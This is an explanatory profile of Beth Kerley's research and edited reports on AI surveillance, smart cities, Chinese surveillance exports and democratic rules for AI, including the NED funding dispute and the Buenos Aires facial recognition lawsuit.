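# Beth Kerley on AI, surveillance and democratic ground rules for AI

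## Who Beth Kerley is and what her work covers

Beth Kerley is a researcher and editor who studies how digital technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes the balance of power between governments and citizens. She is a senior program officer at the International Forum for Democratic Studies, the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a grant-making foundation in Washington funded almost entirely by the US Congress. Since 2022 she has written or edited reports on AI surveillance, rules for AI, the use of AI by activists and watchdog groups, and "smart cities", municipal projects that use sensors, networks and data analysis to run services or inform decisions.

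Kerley came to the subject from history. The National Endowment for Democracy's *About the International Forum for Democratic Studies* lists a Bachelor of Science in Foreign Service from Georgetown University and a PhD in history from Harvard, with fellowships for research in Russia and Ukraine. She worked at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, and at the *Journal of Democracy*, where she was associate and online editor, according to Tech Policy Press' *Beth Kerley*. Her 2022 and 2023 reports list her as a program officer. By October 2025 she was a senior program officer, and in autumn 2026 the Forum still listed her in that post, in charge of its research on emerging technology and on fundamental freedoms. Her editing background is relevant to reading her work because much of what carries her name is other people's work that she commissioned, arranged or summarized.

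### From "liberation technology" to digital control

Around 2010, many people who worked on democracy expected the internet to favor citizens over rulers. Larry Diamond, a political scientist and the Forum's founding co-director, gave this view its catchphrase in a *Journal of Democracy* essay called "Liberation Technology". The reasoning was that someone with a phone could film a beating, publish the film without asking an editor, and find a few thousand others who were angry about it. A government that had controlled its country by controlling newspapers and broadcasters would now have too many speakers to silence.

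Kerley's work starts by asking why that expectation failed. The basic answer in *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI* (Kerley, 2023) is that the technology that lets people communicate openly also makes it easier for a repressive government to watch and harass its opponents, and to drown them out with propaganda. For example, a protest organized on a social network leaves a record of who organized it. *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (Kerley, 2022) adds that sensors and cameras extend this problem beyond online speech to public services and the street.

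She sees the same cycle of hope and correction starting again with newer AI. Kerley (2025), in *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*, recalls that studies of China's "networked authoritarianism", in which a state lets its people go online but controls what they do there, had already reduced the early optimism in the 2010s. Later, some commentators guessed that chatbots would be too hard for censors to control. The popularity of DeepSeek, a Chinese model with built-in censorship of topics such as the Tiananmen Square killings, counts against that guess.

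This history of expectations shows that the strong claim of 2010, that digital technology would free people more or less by itself, was wrong. It doesn't show whether governments or citizens have gained more on balance, and Kerley does not say that citizens are bound to lose. *AI for Civil Society* (Kerley, 2024) opens with Belarusian and Kenyan activists who used chatbots against their governments.

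One recurring subject in Kerley's work is digital authoritarianism, a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control its people. One of her examples is Iran's use of facial recognition to enforce the wearing of the hijab. Another recurring subject is civil society, the groups independent of government and business that act for a public purpose, such as digital rights groups and anticorruption watchdogs. These groups are known as civil society organizations, or CSOs. Kerley puts most of her hopes in them because they can challenge both the state and technology companies.

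"AI" also covers machines that do different things. A facial recognition system turns a picture of a face into a string of numbers, compares it with the strings on file, and returns the closest match. That match is a claim about a particular person, and whether it is right or wrong, the harm depends on what the police do with it. A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and uses those predictions to produce more text. The worries about language models are propaganda that costs little to produce, answers with built-in censorship, and systems whose workings nobody can explain.

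Both kinds of system use machine learning, and they overlap. Kerley notes that a language model can infer personal attributes from how someone writes, which makes it useful for surveillance too. The two kinds may still need different rules. Her 2023 report, published when ChatGPT had most of the public's attention, pointed out that many of the AI systems then affecting democracy looked nothing like a chatbot.

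### NED, the Forum and their money

President Ronald Reagan signed NED into law in 1983, a year after he promised the British Parliament that America would help build free presses, unions, parties and universities abroad. Kirby (2026), in *Whither the National Endowment for Democracy?*, describes NED as a key pillar of Reagan's more aggressive line against the Soviet Union. NED is legally a private nonprofit, but by statute it "shall" receive a grant each year through the State Department. NED reports in its *Statement on NED’s Funding Disruption and Program Suspensions* that Congress directly appropriates 95 percent of its funding. That appropriation grew from just over $117 million in 2014 (Devex, *How the US Government Let Support for Democracy Unravel*) to $315 million in 2025. NED passes money to civic groups abroad and to four "core institutes" with ties to the Republican Party, the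 Democratic Party, business and organized labor.

The Forum, founded in 1994, publishes research, runs workshops and hosts fellowships for activists and scholars. It ties its technology work to Congress's 2017 instruction that NED take on "emerging challenges" to democracy.

This matters most where the subject is China. Congress regards China as a rival and pays for the research, and NED advertises its work as making America safer and more competitive. The money doesn't make a finding about Chinese cameras false, but it gives the Forum a reason to look harder at Chinese exports than at American ones, and a reader who sees only the Forum's output could get a lopsided picture of the market. Kerley partly corrects for this. In her 2022 essay she finds some of the same faults in projects with vendors from democracies, and in her 2025 essay she mentions the US companies that supplied parts of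 China's surveillance system.

Her main recommendation, that CSOs need more support, also calls for caution, since supporting CSOs is what her employer does. Her footnotes let a reader weigh her sources separately. The smart cities essay relies on newspaper investigations and academic research, but also on a report for a commission that Congress set up to scrutinize China.

NED later alleged in court that the Trump administration had cut off access to its funds from January 22, 2025. In February NED suspended support for nearly 2,000 partners and furloughed most of its staff. On February 27 the Forum told its readers that it would suspend activities as of March 1 because NED could not access the funds that Congress had appropriated. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Endowment for Democracy v. United States of America*, NED sued on March 5, and the government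 released about $97 million within days but then held back part of the rest. The Forum was publishing again by July 10.

On August 11 Judge Dabney Friedrich ordered the government to stop withholding NED's 2025 funds, which the Washington Times (2025) reported were up to $95 million. She ruled that the administration had probably broken the law by withholding money over its own policy priorities, but she was not asked to decide whether NED deserves the money. She also found that the shortage had forced NED to dismiss about 35 percent of its workforce, Law&Crime reported.

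Congress has kept funding NED for now, although the White House had proposed ending its funding for 2026. In January 2026 the House voted 291 to 127 against an amendment that would have ended it, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*, and a similar attempt failed in the Senate on January 30. Congress approved another $315 million for NED. In March NED went back to court over about $105 million of that money, which it had not received, but it withdrew its request for a second emergency order within the month. In May the government asked the court to dismiss the whole case, and the docket showed no ruling as of October 29, 2026. The Forum is working again, though the executive branch has twice been slow to release the money Congress approved.

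NED has critics on several sides. Antiwar.com, an anti-interventionist site, charged in *National Endowment for Democracy Confirms Its Funding Has Been Suspended* (2025) that NED meddles in foreign elections and pushes regime change in the name of democracy. Heritage Action, on the American right, called it a major driver of the Left's "censorship and propaganda machine" in *KEY VOTE* (2026) and tied the charge to NED's work against Russian and Chinese disinformation. Kirby, who used to work for one of the core institutes, complains that since the 2025 cuts a growing share of the money has paid for rents and executive salaries in Washington. But NED says that 83 cents of each dollar go to grassroots efforts, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) told the House that ending the funding would damage American leadership and the promotion of free markets.

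The Chamber and Antiwar.com both treat NED as an instrument of American influence but disagree about whether that is good. The censorship charge comes closest to Kerley's field, but it fits her writing badly. In her 2025 essay, she attacks governments that use laws on "fake news" and online harms to punish their critics.

### What she wrote, and what she edited

The main publications, in order of date, with her part in each:

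- June 2022, *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*. This was the first report in the Forum's series on emerging technology, which Kerley edits. Steven Feldstein is the lead author, and the arguments belong to him and his fellow contributors. It is the source of his term "swing states", for partly open countries whose weak safeguards may make authoritarian digital models attractive.
- December 2022, *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities*. Kerley is the author of the opening essay, on the risks that smart cities pose to democracy. Kerley, Kasenally and colleagues (2022) share the volume: Roukaya Kasenally wrote the chapter on Mauritius, and Bárbara Simão and Blenda Santos the one on Brazil. The essay and the volume have the same title, so it is easy to credit her with the case studies by mistake.
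- March 2023, *The Digitalization of Democracy*. Kerley is the editor. Izdebski, Turashvili and Harutyunyan (2023), from Poland, Georgia and Armenia, wrote the essays, which deal with automation and government accountability.
- October 2023, *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*. Hers is the only name on the cover, but the text describes her as its compiler. It distills a private workshop that brought roughly forty people to Buenos Aires that May to discuss how to govern AI by democratic principles and through democratic processes. The points come from the participants, do not necessarily reflect a consensus among them, and are not official positions of NED.
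- October 2024, *Leveraging AI for Democracy*. Kerley is the author of the lead essay, on what CSOs can do with AI. Carl Miller and Fernanda Campagnucci wrote the other two.
- February 2025, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism*. The author is Valentin Weber, a cybersecurity expert, and the title is his term for rule that depends on collecting and combining very large amounts of data about people. Tech Policy Press includes it in the series that Kerley edits and contributes to. It appeared on February 11, less than three weeks before the Forum shut its doors.
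- October 2025, *Autocrats’ Digital Advances Underscore the Need for Civil Society*. Kerley is the sole author. The essay appeared in Tech Policy Press, an outside publication, and the views in it are her own.

Kerley's essays from 2022, 2024 and 2025 are the best sources for her personal opinions. The 2023 report is harder to use this way because a claim in its bullet points may be a participant's view that she merely thought worth recording. Its introduction is in her voice, though, and she chose what to keep from two days of discussion. She also edits shorter pieces, including the Forum's newsletter *Digital Directions*, co-edited with Adam Fivenson. Other people wrote the December 2024 issue.

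Her talks and podcasts need even more careful attribution, because she is often the one asking the questions. The Forum launched the smart cities report with an online event in February 2023. The announcement, National Endowment for Democracy's *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (2023), lists Simão and Kasenally as presenting their findings, Diamond as commentator, and Kerley as moderator. An episode of the Forum's podcast, National Endowment for Democracy's *Power 3.0*, features Kasenally as the guest, with Kerley and Christopher Walker, then a NED vice president, appearing for the Endowment. A search for Kerley's name will turn up the episode's claim that a Chinese-supplied camera network could speed up democratic decline in Mauritius, but Kasenally is the one who argues this.

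## Smart cities and the export of surveillance technology

A "smart city" project can be as harmless as free public Wi-Fi or a website for city services. The December 2022 essay *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* is mostly about larger projects, which continuously collect data from cameras, meters and phones to run services or watch the streets. Kerley sees three sources of risk: the authoritarian governments and companies that often supply the systems, the secrecy in which cities buy them, and the new capacity to collect data about residents.

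The choice of vendor matters because a city may not fully control the technology it buys. China has exported smart city technology to more than a hundred countries. Kerley worries that Beijing could take data through hidden "backdoors", use data to make its propaganda more effective, or gain leverage over governments that depend on Chinese networks. Her evidence is uneven, since she treats a backdoor in a Pakistani police database as fact, but the newspaper headline in her footnote is about an accusation in a lawsuit.

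If officials choose a smart city system without publishing the contract or asking residents what they need, a company selling a complete package can end up setting the city's priorities. Once the system is running, someone can use the data for discrimination or political manipulation unless the law prevents it.

Weak institutions increase these risks. A small circle that decides in private is more likely to overlook or disregard the dangers of an autocratic vendor. It also has little reason to study the effects on human rights before signing a contract, or to protect the data afterward. Kerley cites Steven Feldstein's finding that governments that curtail political liberties tend to go on to abuse surveillance technology. She fears that democratic decline will invite abuse, which will in turn speed up the decline. She therefore pays special attention to "swing states", the term Feldstein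 used in the Forum's June 2022 report on AI surveillance.

### How a meter reading becomes a police lead

Kerley takes her clearest example from Samantha Hoffman, who studies China's use of technology for political control. A smart electricity meter gives the utility and its customers more accurate readings, but the police can use the same readings to look for "abnormal" behavior that might point to an "illegal" gathering.

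Suppose a meter reports a household's consumption every fifteen minutes so that the utility can bill for it. Several months of readings also show what a normal evening in that apartment looks like, so software can detect a jump in consumption one Tuesday night. The jump means little by itself, since the family may have bought a heater. But if the police can combine it with data from a street camera that recognized eight visitors and with the visitors' chat accounts, they have a guest list. They can get it without installing a listening device, using sensors that were each installed for an ordinary purpose.

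Engineers call this combining of sources "data fusion". Because of it, a city can review and approve its meters, cameras and streetlights one by one and still miss the main danger. Kerley's most extreme case is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in western China, which combines data this way and flags "dangerous" people to the police.

### Mauritius, Brazil and Belgrade

Mauritius has one of Huawei's Safe Cities, the company's security-focused version of the smart city. In *Is Digitalization Endangering Democracy in Mauritius?*, her chapter in the same 2022 volume, Kasenally reports that the project launched in December 2019 with a plan for 4,000 cameras that can recognize faces and license plates. When she wrote, 2,760 of them were working.

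In a longer study for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, Kasenally found that officials had at first discussed only an upgrade of the police's existing cameras. Then in early 2015 Huawei sent the government an unsolicited bid, and the plan grew into a Safe City project. The public first heard of it in the 2016 budget speech.

A loan from the Export-Import Bank of China covers the cost of the system, which Kasenally puts at $455 million. Officials waived competitive bidding so they could choose Mauritius Telecom, a company with state ties, to run it. When members of parliament asked questions, the government pointed to confidentiality clauses. Mauritius has a strong data protection law on paper, but the prime minister can override it for reasons of national security, defense or public security.

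The national Audit Office examined the police's contracts with Mauritius Telecom and criticized their opacity, according to L'Express' *Rapport de l'Audit- Safe City* (2021), so Kasenally's claim that the project evaded every form of oversight is slightly too strong. The contracts bind later governments that had no part in the deal. One, for the cameras and command center, costs $410 million over 20 years, with $13 million due in advance, $16.6 million a year for seven years, and $21.6 million a year after that. The other is a $46 million lease of radio equipment.

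The list of the system's parts in Mauritius Telecom's *About Safe City* matches the one in Huawei's *Safe Mauritius, the Inspiration for Heaven* almost word for word, a small sign that Huawei shaped the project.

Kasenally documents an opportunity for abuse but does not report a case in which officials used the cameras against an opponent. Members of parliament told her that when they asked the police for footage of crimes in their constituencies, the police replied that the cameras were not working or that they had no access to the images. The police could be hiding selective use of the cameras, or the system could work badly.

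The government that built the network tried to block social media during the November 2024 campaign, and its opponents won all 60 elected seats, according to BTI's *Mauritius* (2026), a country report from a German index of political change. The cameras evidently did not keep the government in power, though one election can't show what effect they had.

Most smart city vendors in Brazil are Brazilian. In *Brazilian Smart Cities*, Simão and Santos found the same secrecy whether the vendor was domestic or foreign. Several of their requests for information received incomplete answers or none. Almost no authority reported assessing the effects on data protection or human rights. Banning Chinese vendors would not solve these problems.

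Brazil's Charter for Smart Cities sets out good principles. It was developed through three rounds of consultation with more than 200 civil society participants and contains 163 recommendations, but cities mostly had not put them into practice. Kerley thinks officials in democracies may commonly be tempted to treat "efficiency" as an indisputable goal and look for technology to achieve it.

Kerley again objects to a high-level deal that bypassed normal procurement, this time for Belgrade's network of Huawei cameras. The Forum's June 2022 report includes a case study of the city by Danilo Krivokapić. Campaigners in Belgrade have made a public map showing where the cameras are.

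### Weber's four technologies

The Forum's February 2025 report, *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* (Weber, 2025), examines four kinds of technology that could in future help China's government, and governments that buy from China, collect more data or make more use of the data they have. Kerley edited the report and helped to conceive it, but the claims are Weber's. Some of those claims are based on much more present-day use than others.

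AI surveillance is already widely used. It includes facial recognition cameras and the "city brain", a platform that combines data from traffic cameras, energy meters and city records into a live model of the city, displayed in a command center. Hundreds of Chinese cities have one, and Kuala Lumpur imported a version for traffic in 2018. According to Weber, more than eighty countries have some kind of Chinese AI surveillance product. He adds that officials in some countries just store the data and use it haphazardly against particular people, rather than to manage a whole population.

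China also has a central bank digital currency, which is state money in electronic form. Because no commercial bank or payment app has to stand between the user and the state, officials could see purchases directly and block them. But Chinese consumers have mostly stayed with the apps they already had, and Weber found only a little over ten thousand downloads of the currency's app on Google's store. The currency has done better between banks, accounting for nearly half of the transactions on mBridge, a platform for cross-border payments.

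Neurotechnology reads or alters brain activity, and immersive technology, such as virtual reality headsets, records pupil dilation and eye movements that may reveal what a person feels. Both are on sale, but almost all accounts of their use for political control are forecasts. In 2023, a researcher at a Chinese police university proposed that interrogators use brainwave monitors as a better lie detector. Weber notes that devices worn outside the skull are still very inaccurate. He also finds that Pico, China's leading headset maker, had 7 percent of the world market in early 2024, compared with 64 percent for Meta.

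Quantum computers could break the encryption that protects most online messages, possibly by the early 2030s according to an estimate Weber cites. Some of the harm may start sooner, because governments can store encrypted messages now and read them once quantum computers can decrypt them. An activist's message from 2025 could be used as evidence against her ten years later.

He makes seven recommendations:

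- Track the spread of Chinese surveillance technology in one database that somebody keeps up to date.
- Write rules for data from brains and bodies, including a ban on real-time police access in democracies.
- Keep AI systems transparent and limit the fusion of data.
- Develop technology that protects privacy, such as machine learning that leaves data on separate machines.
- Slow China's progress toward code-breaking quantum computers, and put no backdoors in new encryption at home.
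- Move civil society groups to encryption that quantum computers can't break.
- Take a larger part in the bodies that set technical standards.

The advice to civil society on encryption is the most practical, since groups can act on it without waiting for a government and acting too early does little harm. The central database would also help with a recurring problem in this subject, the lack of a full list of what China has sold.

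### Kerley's part in the Hoover discussion

Kerley moderated a discussion of the report at Stanford on April 28, 2025, with Weber and Charles Mok, a former Hong Kong legislator. The transcript is in the Hoover Institution's *Digital Authoritarianism and Strategies to Promote a Democratic Digital Future* (2025). Several of her questions addressed weak points in the report. She asked how much a digital currency would add if the Communist Party can probably already see what people do on Alipay and WeChat. Weber answered that it would remove friction, but that adoption had been very slow. Mok thought the Party could simply nationalize Alipay if it wanted more control. If they are right, the currency would change less in China than in a country whose banks are still independent.

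She also asked Weber where he stood in the scholarly debate over whether China's system can take root elsewhere, and asked both men about democratic alternatives, including tools that protect privacy.

In brief remarks of her own, Kerley separated the risk that local police learn to identify protesters from the risk that data flows back to China, where it might train AI. The distinction is useful because the risks need different remedies. Storing data locally could reduce the flow to China without protecting protesters. She also warned that vague provisions in the new UN convention against cybercrime could help governments punish speech. Near the end, she partly defended the now unfashionable techno-optimism of the 1990s because she sees a lasting human instinct for freedom behind it.

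Kerley and Christopher Walker cohosted the 2022 Power 3.0 podcast episode *Can Democratic Norms Catch Up with AI Surveillance?* Their guest was Vidushi Marda of Article 19, a free-expression group.

### Does the Chinese model spread with the equipment?

In 2022 Kerley acknowledged that Chinese systems might work "somewhat differently" abroad, without the institutions that surround them in China, but argued that they could still do harm. One of her examples was Uganda and Zambia, where Huawei technicians helped the authorities spy on political opponents. In October 2025 she went further, writing that the Chinese model was spreading quickly and taking root abroad.

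Her new evidence was a leak from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company. By her account, the documents showed Geedge offering a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, which client governments could install at will. This weakens Mok's argument, made about two years before the Hoover event, that the firewall is very hard to export because it needs so many people and so much control over telecom companies. He gave Cambodia's unsuccessful attempt as an example. At Hoover he added that China doesn't have to export the whole system, since companies such as Huawei can fill the gaps. The Geedge documents suggest that a government can buy much of the filtering as a product, though it won't necessarily get China's results.

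Weber replies to skeptics who say that China's surveillance depends on a huge, disciplined security apparatus that other countries lack. He points out that East Germany had one secret police officer for every 166 people, while China a decade ago had slightly fewer than one uniformed officer for every 700. The comparison mixes secret police with ordinary police and leaves out China's informers, so it proves less than he suggests. His better argument is that a government doesn't need to match China to frighten people away from a protest.

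In the same 2025 essay, Kerley complicates the idea of a "Chinese model" by citing an investigation showing that US companies had long supplied building blocks of China's surveillance state. She concludes that the issue can't be only where a technology comes from.

Trade data support Kerley's argument. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. For smart city deals alone, China had 158 and Germany 124.

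After allowing for trade in other advanced technology, the economists found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy surveillance AI from China than from other exporters. US exports showed no such bias. These governments also buy more from China in years of unrest. Their purchases weren't already rising beforehand, which suggests that the unrest prompts the buying.

This is good evidence about motives but weaker evidence about effects. Beraja and colleagues found that the imports coincide with a decline in democratic institutions, but a government cracking down would probably buy cameras and weaken the courts at the same time. The data also cover only deals that companies or the press made public.

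*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) is the most direct test of effects, covering 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received Huawei technology, Carter and Carter used countries that had received none to estimate what would have happened without it. They measured the effect as the difference between that estimate and what actually happened.

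In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring each rose by about 20 to 25 percent of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online content rose by about 10 percent of the gap. Carter and Carter found no clear or consistent effect in democracies. Civil society, the rule of law and free media each seemed to offer protection, which is close to Kerley's earlier argument about weak institutions.

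For projects worth at least $1 million, the estimated rise in social media monitoring was about half as large in democracies as in autocracies (0.20 against 0.40 on the same scale). The estimate for democracies was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but this does not show that there was no rise.

The gap is bigger for smart cities, because all four measures concern the internet and none covers street cameras. The data also end two years before the Safe City in Mauritius launched. So there is decent evidence that Huawei's technology has helped autocrats control the internet, but no comparable evidence yet about Safe Cities.

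Newer research on cameras mostly covers spending. Eleven African countries, including Mauritius, have spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking, according to Global Issues' *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026). The true total is higher, since governments often keep this spending secret and two of the eleven provided no figures. Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the underlying study, says in IPS's *AI* (2026) that African governments use these systems to monitor dissent.

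The spread may also result less from a plan in Beijing than the word "export" implies. *The Global Expansion of PRC Surveillance Technology* finds no apparent unified strategy to export repression, even though its publisher, the International Republican Institute, is one of NED's core institutes and has good reason to look for one. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, goes further, arguing that scholars have substantially overstated China's part.

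### Does surveillance give rulers the control they want?

Even a government that acquires China's whole system may not learn what its people want. Kerley's 2022 essay draws on an argument by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that autocrats hope to learn from data what their subjects want without the risk of elections or open debate. But the leader's ideology influences what the system is built to detect and how officials interpret the results, so the data tend to confirm what he already believed. He then makes bad policy and gets no warning before he eventually faces unrest.

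People also change their behavior when they know someone is watching. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a paper on this "Digital Dictator's Dilemma": the more a state represses its citizens, the more they hide, and the less its AI can learn from their data.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) add a problem that better data would not remove. A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. Suppose that 100 people in a city of one million are organizing a protest. A system that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would point the police to 90 organizers and about 10,000 uninvolved people. With a stricter threshold, it might flag only 1,000 uninvolved people but miss half of the organizers.

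They think China's government swings between these errors, a pattern they call "threshold whiplash". Their example is the "zero covid" policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for almost three years. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and Beijing abruptly loosened the rules in December.

The arithmetic is right, but it limits a government only if arresting innocent people harms the government's own interests. In Xinjiang the authorities accepted that harm on a huge scale. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that digital surveillance can chill speech and identify opponents, at least in the short run. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, adds that someone still has to carry out the arrests, and police can shirk, disobey or defect.

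These are mostly arguments against predicting and controlling whole populations, the goal of city brains. They are much less reassuring for an opponent whom the police already know. When Ugandan security officials went after Bobi Wine, a musician who was challenging the president, they could identify him without an algorithm but needed help reading his encrypted messages, which Huawei's engineers provided.

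## The 2023 report on democratic ground rules for AI

Governments often buy surveillance systems before anyone has decided who may use them, on whom, and who can check how they are used. *Setting Democratic Ground Rules for AI*, the Forum's October 2023 report, is about how citizens could get better rules for AI and a say in writing them.

The report draws on a workshop that Chequeado, an Argentine fact-checking organization, hosted in Buenos Aires on May 11 and 12, 2023. Most participants were based in Latin America. They came mainly from digital rights groups, open data groups and universities, with a few from companies. This mix probably explains why the report has more on cameras and contracts than on how companies train their models.

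Kerley was compiling other people's points in the report, so a better guide to what she thinks matters most is her article in the online magazine *Persuasion*, where she makes many of the same points in her own voice. She starts with human responsibility, then turns to harms that change as the technology does, conflicts between democratic values, and the need for activists to find new partners. She leaves out the participants' call for binding law, their complaints about free trials and security exemptions, and their advice that an organization should sometimes not use AI at all. She is firmer about what goes wrong than about what to do. Her version for the Forum's newsletter, *Digital Directions* (Kerley 2023), omits the same three things.

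Kerley, who usually moderated such events, presented the findings at the report's online launch on October 24, 2023. Natalia Carfi of the Open Data Charter and Eduardo Carrillo of TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, commented on them.

### Who answers for a computer's decision

The argument begins with who is responsible for AI. Krzysztof Izdebski, a Polish participant who had also written for the Forum's March 2023 report *The Digitalization of Democracy*, rejected the notion of "responsible or ethical AI". In his view, it is the people and institutions that create and use a program who have to be responsible. Some participants objected even to the phrase "accountable AI".

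Suppose a welfare office turns down an application because its software scored the applicant as a likely fraud. If the official can only say that the computer decided, the applicant has no reasons to challenge. Workshop participants argued that many democratic constitutions already guarantee due process, so an agency that can't explain its decision has violated that principle, whatever software it used. They also warned that too much talk of AI as a "black box" distracts people from what they can inspect, such as who bought the system and whom it affects. This is probably the most useful idea in the report, because people can act on it without understanding neural networks.

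Data protection law has traditionally covered "personally identifiable information", such as a name or an ID number. But a file of phone locations with the names removed still shows where each phone is at night and during the working day, which is often enough to identify its owner. Asking for consent doesn't fully solve this, because if enough people in a neighborhood share their data, a company can draw conclusions about a neighbor who refused.

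Citizens who want to object face several obstacles. Companies and governments often keep their systems secret. Companies can also pay experts more than governments or CSOs can, and some agencies let companies design the tender or the impact assessment despite the conflict of interest. Vocabulary can also cause confusion, because engineers often use "trustworthy" to mean fast and accurate, while an official may take it to mean fair. Some CSOs had become reluctant to advise companies after finding that developers used their involvement to appear legitimate and then ignored their recommendations.

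### Rules that exist only on paper

Participants described several ways to get around rules that look adequate, including free trials. Procurement rules usually apply when a government spends money, so if a vendor lends the police a camera system for six months, there may be no tender, no competing bids and no published contract. By the end of the trial, the officers know the system and it holds their data, which gives the city a strong reason to buy it.

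Another is the exemption for national security. A privacy law may restrict the collection of facial data but exempt state security agencies, which are the most likely to want it. Exemptions also weaken laws on access to information. In May 2025 Amnesty International asked Argentina's security ministry about its use of facial recognition. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), the ministry answered only part of the request, citing national security. It refused to answer questions about its monitoring of social media, saying that intelligence work is confidential. The ministry relied on an exception in Argentina's 2016 law on access to public information.

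Impact assessments can fail more quietly. If a developer may keep its assessment private, it has little incentive to fix the problems it finds.

### When democratic values conflict

According to the report, good principles can conflict. Collecting as little data as possible protects privacy, but testing for bias may require sensitive data. For example, a camera network might wrongly flag 1 in every 1,000 light-skinned passersby and 5 in every 1,000 dark-skinned ones. If a quarter of the passersby are dark-skinned, the overall error rate is 2 in 1,000. An auditor without data on skin color would see only that overall rate and couldn't tell that dark-skinned passersby are five times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

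Participants mentioned sandboxes, contained trials in which a team can test a data set and drop it if privacy proves too hard to protect. They also worried that someone might choose a community for such a trial without its meaningful consent. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 similarly lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data won't do, but requires them to delete it afterward.

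The conflict over open and closed models is harder to resolve. Closed models leave power with a few large companies and make outside scrutiny difficult. Anyone can adapt an open model, including people who want to mass-produce hate speech, and small developers may have less money to spend on preventing harm. Kerley describes this as a valid disagreement among supporters of democracy. Public contracts allow a middle option, because a city can require a vendor to show its code to independent auditors without making it public.

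Privacy law itself can also serve the wrong side. In Brazil officials have invoked data protection to avoid releasing public information.

### The remedies

Several of the proposed remedies use powers that democracies already have. Activists can sue under privacy law or request public records. Governments can set conditions on what they buy, such as requiring that code be auditable and work with other vendors' products. In her notes, Kerley credits *The Digitalization of Democracy* with the idea that public buyers could also penalize companies whose products support digital authoritarianism abroad.

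Other remedies would need new rules or institutions. These include third-party audits, public registers of algorithmic harms, and algorithmic impact assessments that developers publish and repeat after the system is in use. Several participants thought binding law was essential because companies can abandon voluntary guidelines.

CSOs with technical skills can test systems themselves. They can audit source code, study leaked data, or attack a company's product with its permission to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Amnesty and its local partners used a simpler method in October 2025. Buenos Aires doesn't publish the locations of its cameras, so volunteers used Google Street View to map those in eight blocks around the National Congress.

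The report also recommends alliances with journalists, who can publicize cases, and with unions, which have political weight in Latin America and whose members are increasingly managed by software. As one participant put it, "not everything needs to be a dataset," and sometimes the right decision is not to deploy AI.

### The Buenos Aires facial recognition case

The report's example of strategic litigation came from Buenos Aires, where the participants were meeting. In 2019 the city launched a system to find fugitives with street cameras. The software took ID numbers from CONARC, the national list of wanted people, fetched the matching photographs from the national population registry, and alerted the police when it matched one of those faces on camera.

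The Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino (ODIA), a digital rights group, sued in 2020 using an *amparo*, a fast-track action to protect basic rights. CELS, a long-established human rights organization, joined as a claimant. Other groups, including a union of state employees, filed supporting briefs, so the case was also a test of the alliances that the report recommends.

CELS told the court that, by the city's own count, the system had led to 1,648 people being brought before the courts and to 141 false positives, or about one for every twelve people brought in. The city blamed errors in CONARC and in court paperwork, and said there had been no false positives since it adjusted the system in September 2019. This explanation is plausible, because if a clerk enters the wrong ID number on a warrant, the software fetches an innocent person's photograph and the camera then correctly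 recognizes that person. But city officials chose to connect the cameras to a list with known errors, and the workshop wanted people to be held accountable for decisions of this kind.

CELS (2023) reports that Judge Andrés Gallardo, who heard the case, obtained the registry's records and found almost 10 million queries about 7.5 million people. Amnesty puts the wanted list at no more than 40,000. An expert analysis found that 15,459 people in the search engine were not on the list. The city could also consult the registry for other investigations, so the queries don't prove that the police used the cameras to look for all those people. According to ODIA's president, the requests did not specify their purpose, so an outsider can't tell whether the police did.

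When Gallardo ordered the system suspended in April 2022, the city had already stopped using it, so the order kept it from restarting. In July the city's highest court removed him from the case, which La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022) reported as a ruling in the city's favor. His successor, Elena Liberatori, ruled on September 7 that the city had implemented the system unconstitutionally. Badillo, in *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*, notes that hers was one of very few known rulings to treat privacy as a collective right as well as an individual one. That view of privacy fits the workshop's point about the neighbor who never consented.

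On April 28, 2023, two weeks before the workshop, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC, in *Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2023), upheld her decision and added conditions. The city could restart the system only if:

- the oversight bodies required by law existed and were working;
- tests had examined whether the software affects people differently according to their personal characteristics;
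- the city had informed residents who asked, through neighborhood security forums, how the system works and which rules govern it.

The judges refused to strike down facial recognition itself. They thought that would be premature when the legal safeguards had never been in place, and that courts should not replace the policy choices of elected bodies. So CELS is right that the city lost, but the ruling still allows the city to bring the system back if it meets the conditions. Token consultation of the kind participants complained about could also satisfy the third condition, because officials must answer residents' comments but can decide for themselves whether to change the system.

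In February 2024 a court kept the system switched off because the parties had not agreed on how to audit it, according to Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires’ controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo*. The city had told the judges that it had bought a license, not the software, and that the developer would not reveal the source code. The contractor later said it couldn't provide the information either, because it was itself licensing another company's product.

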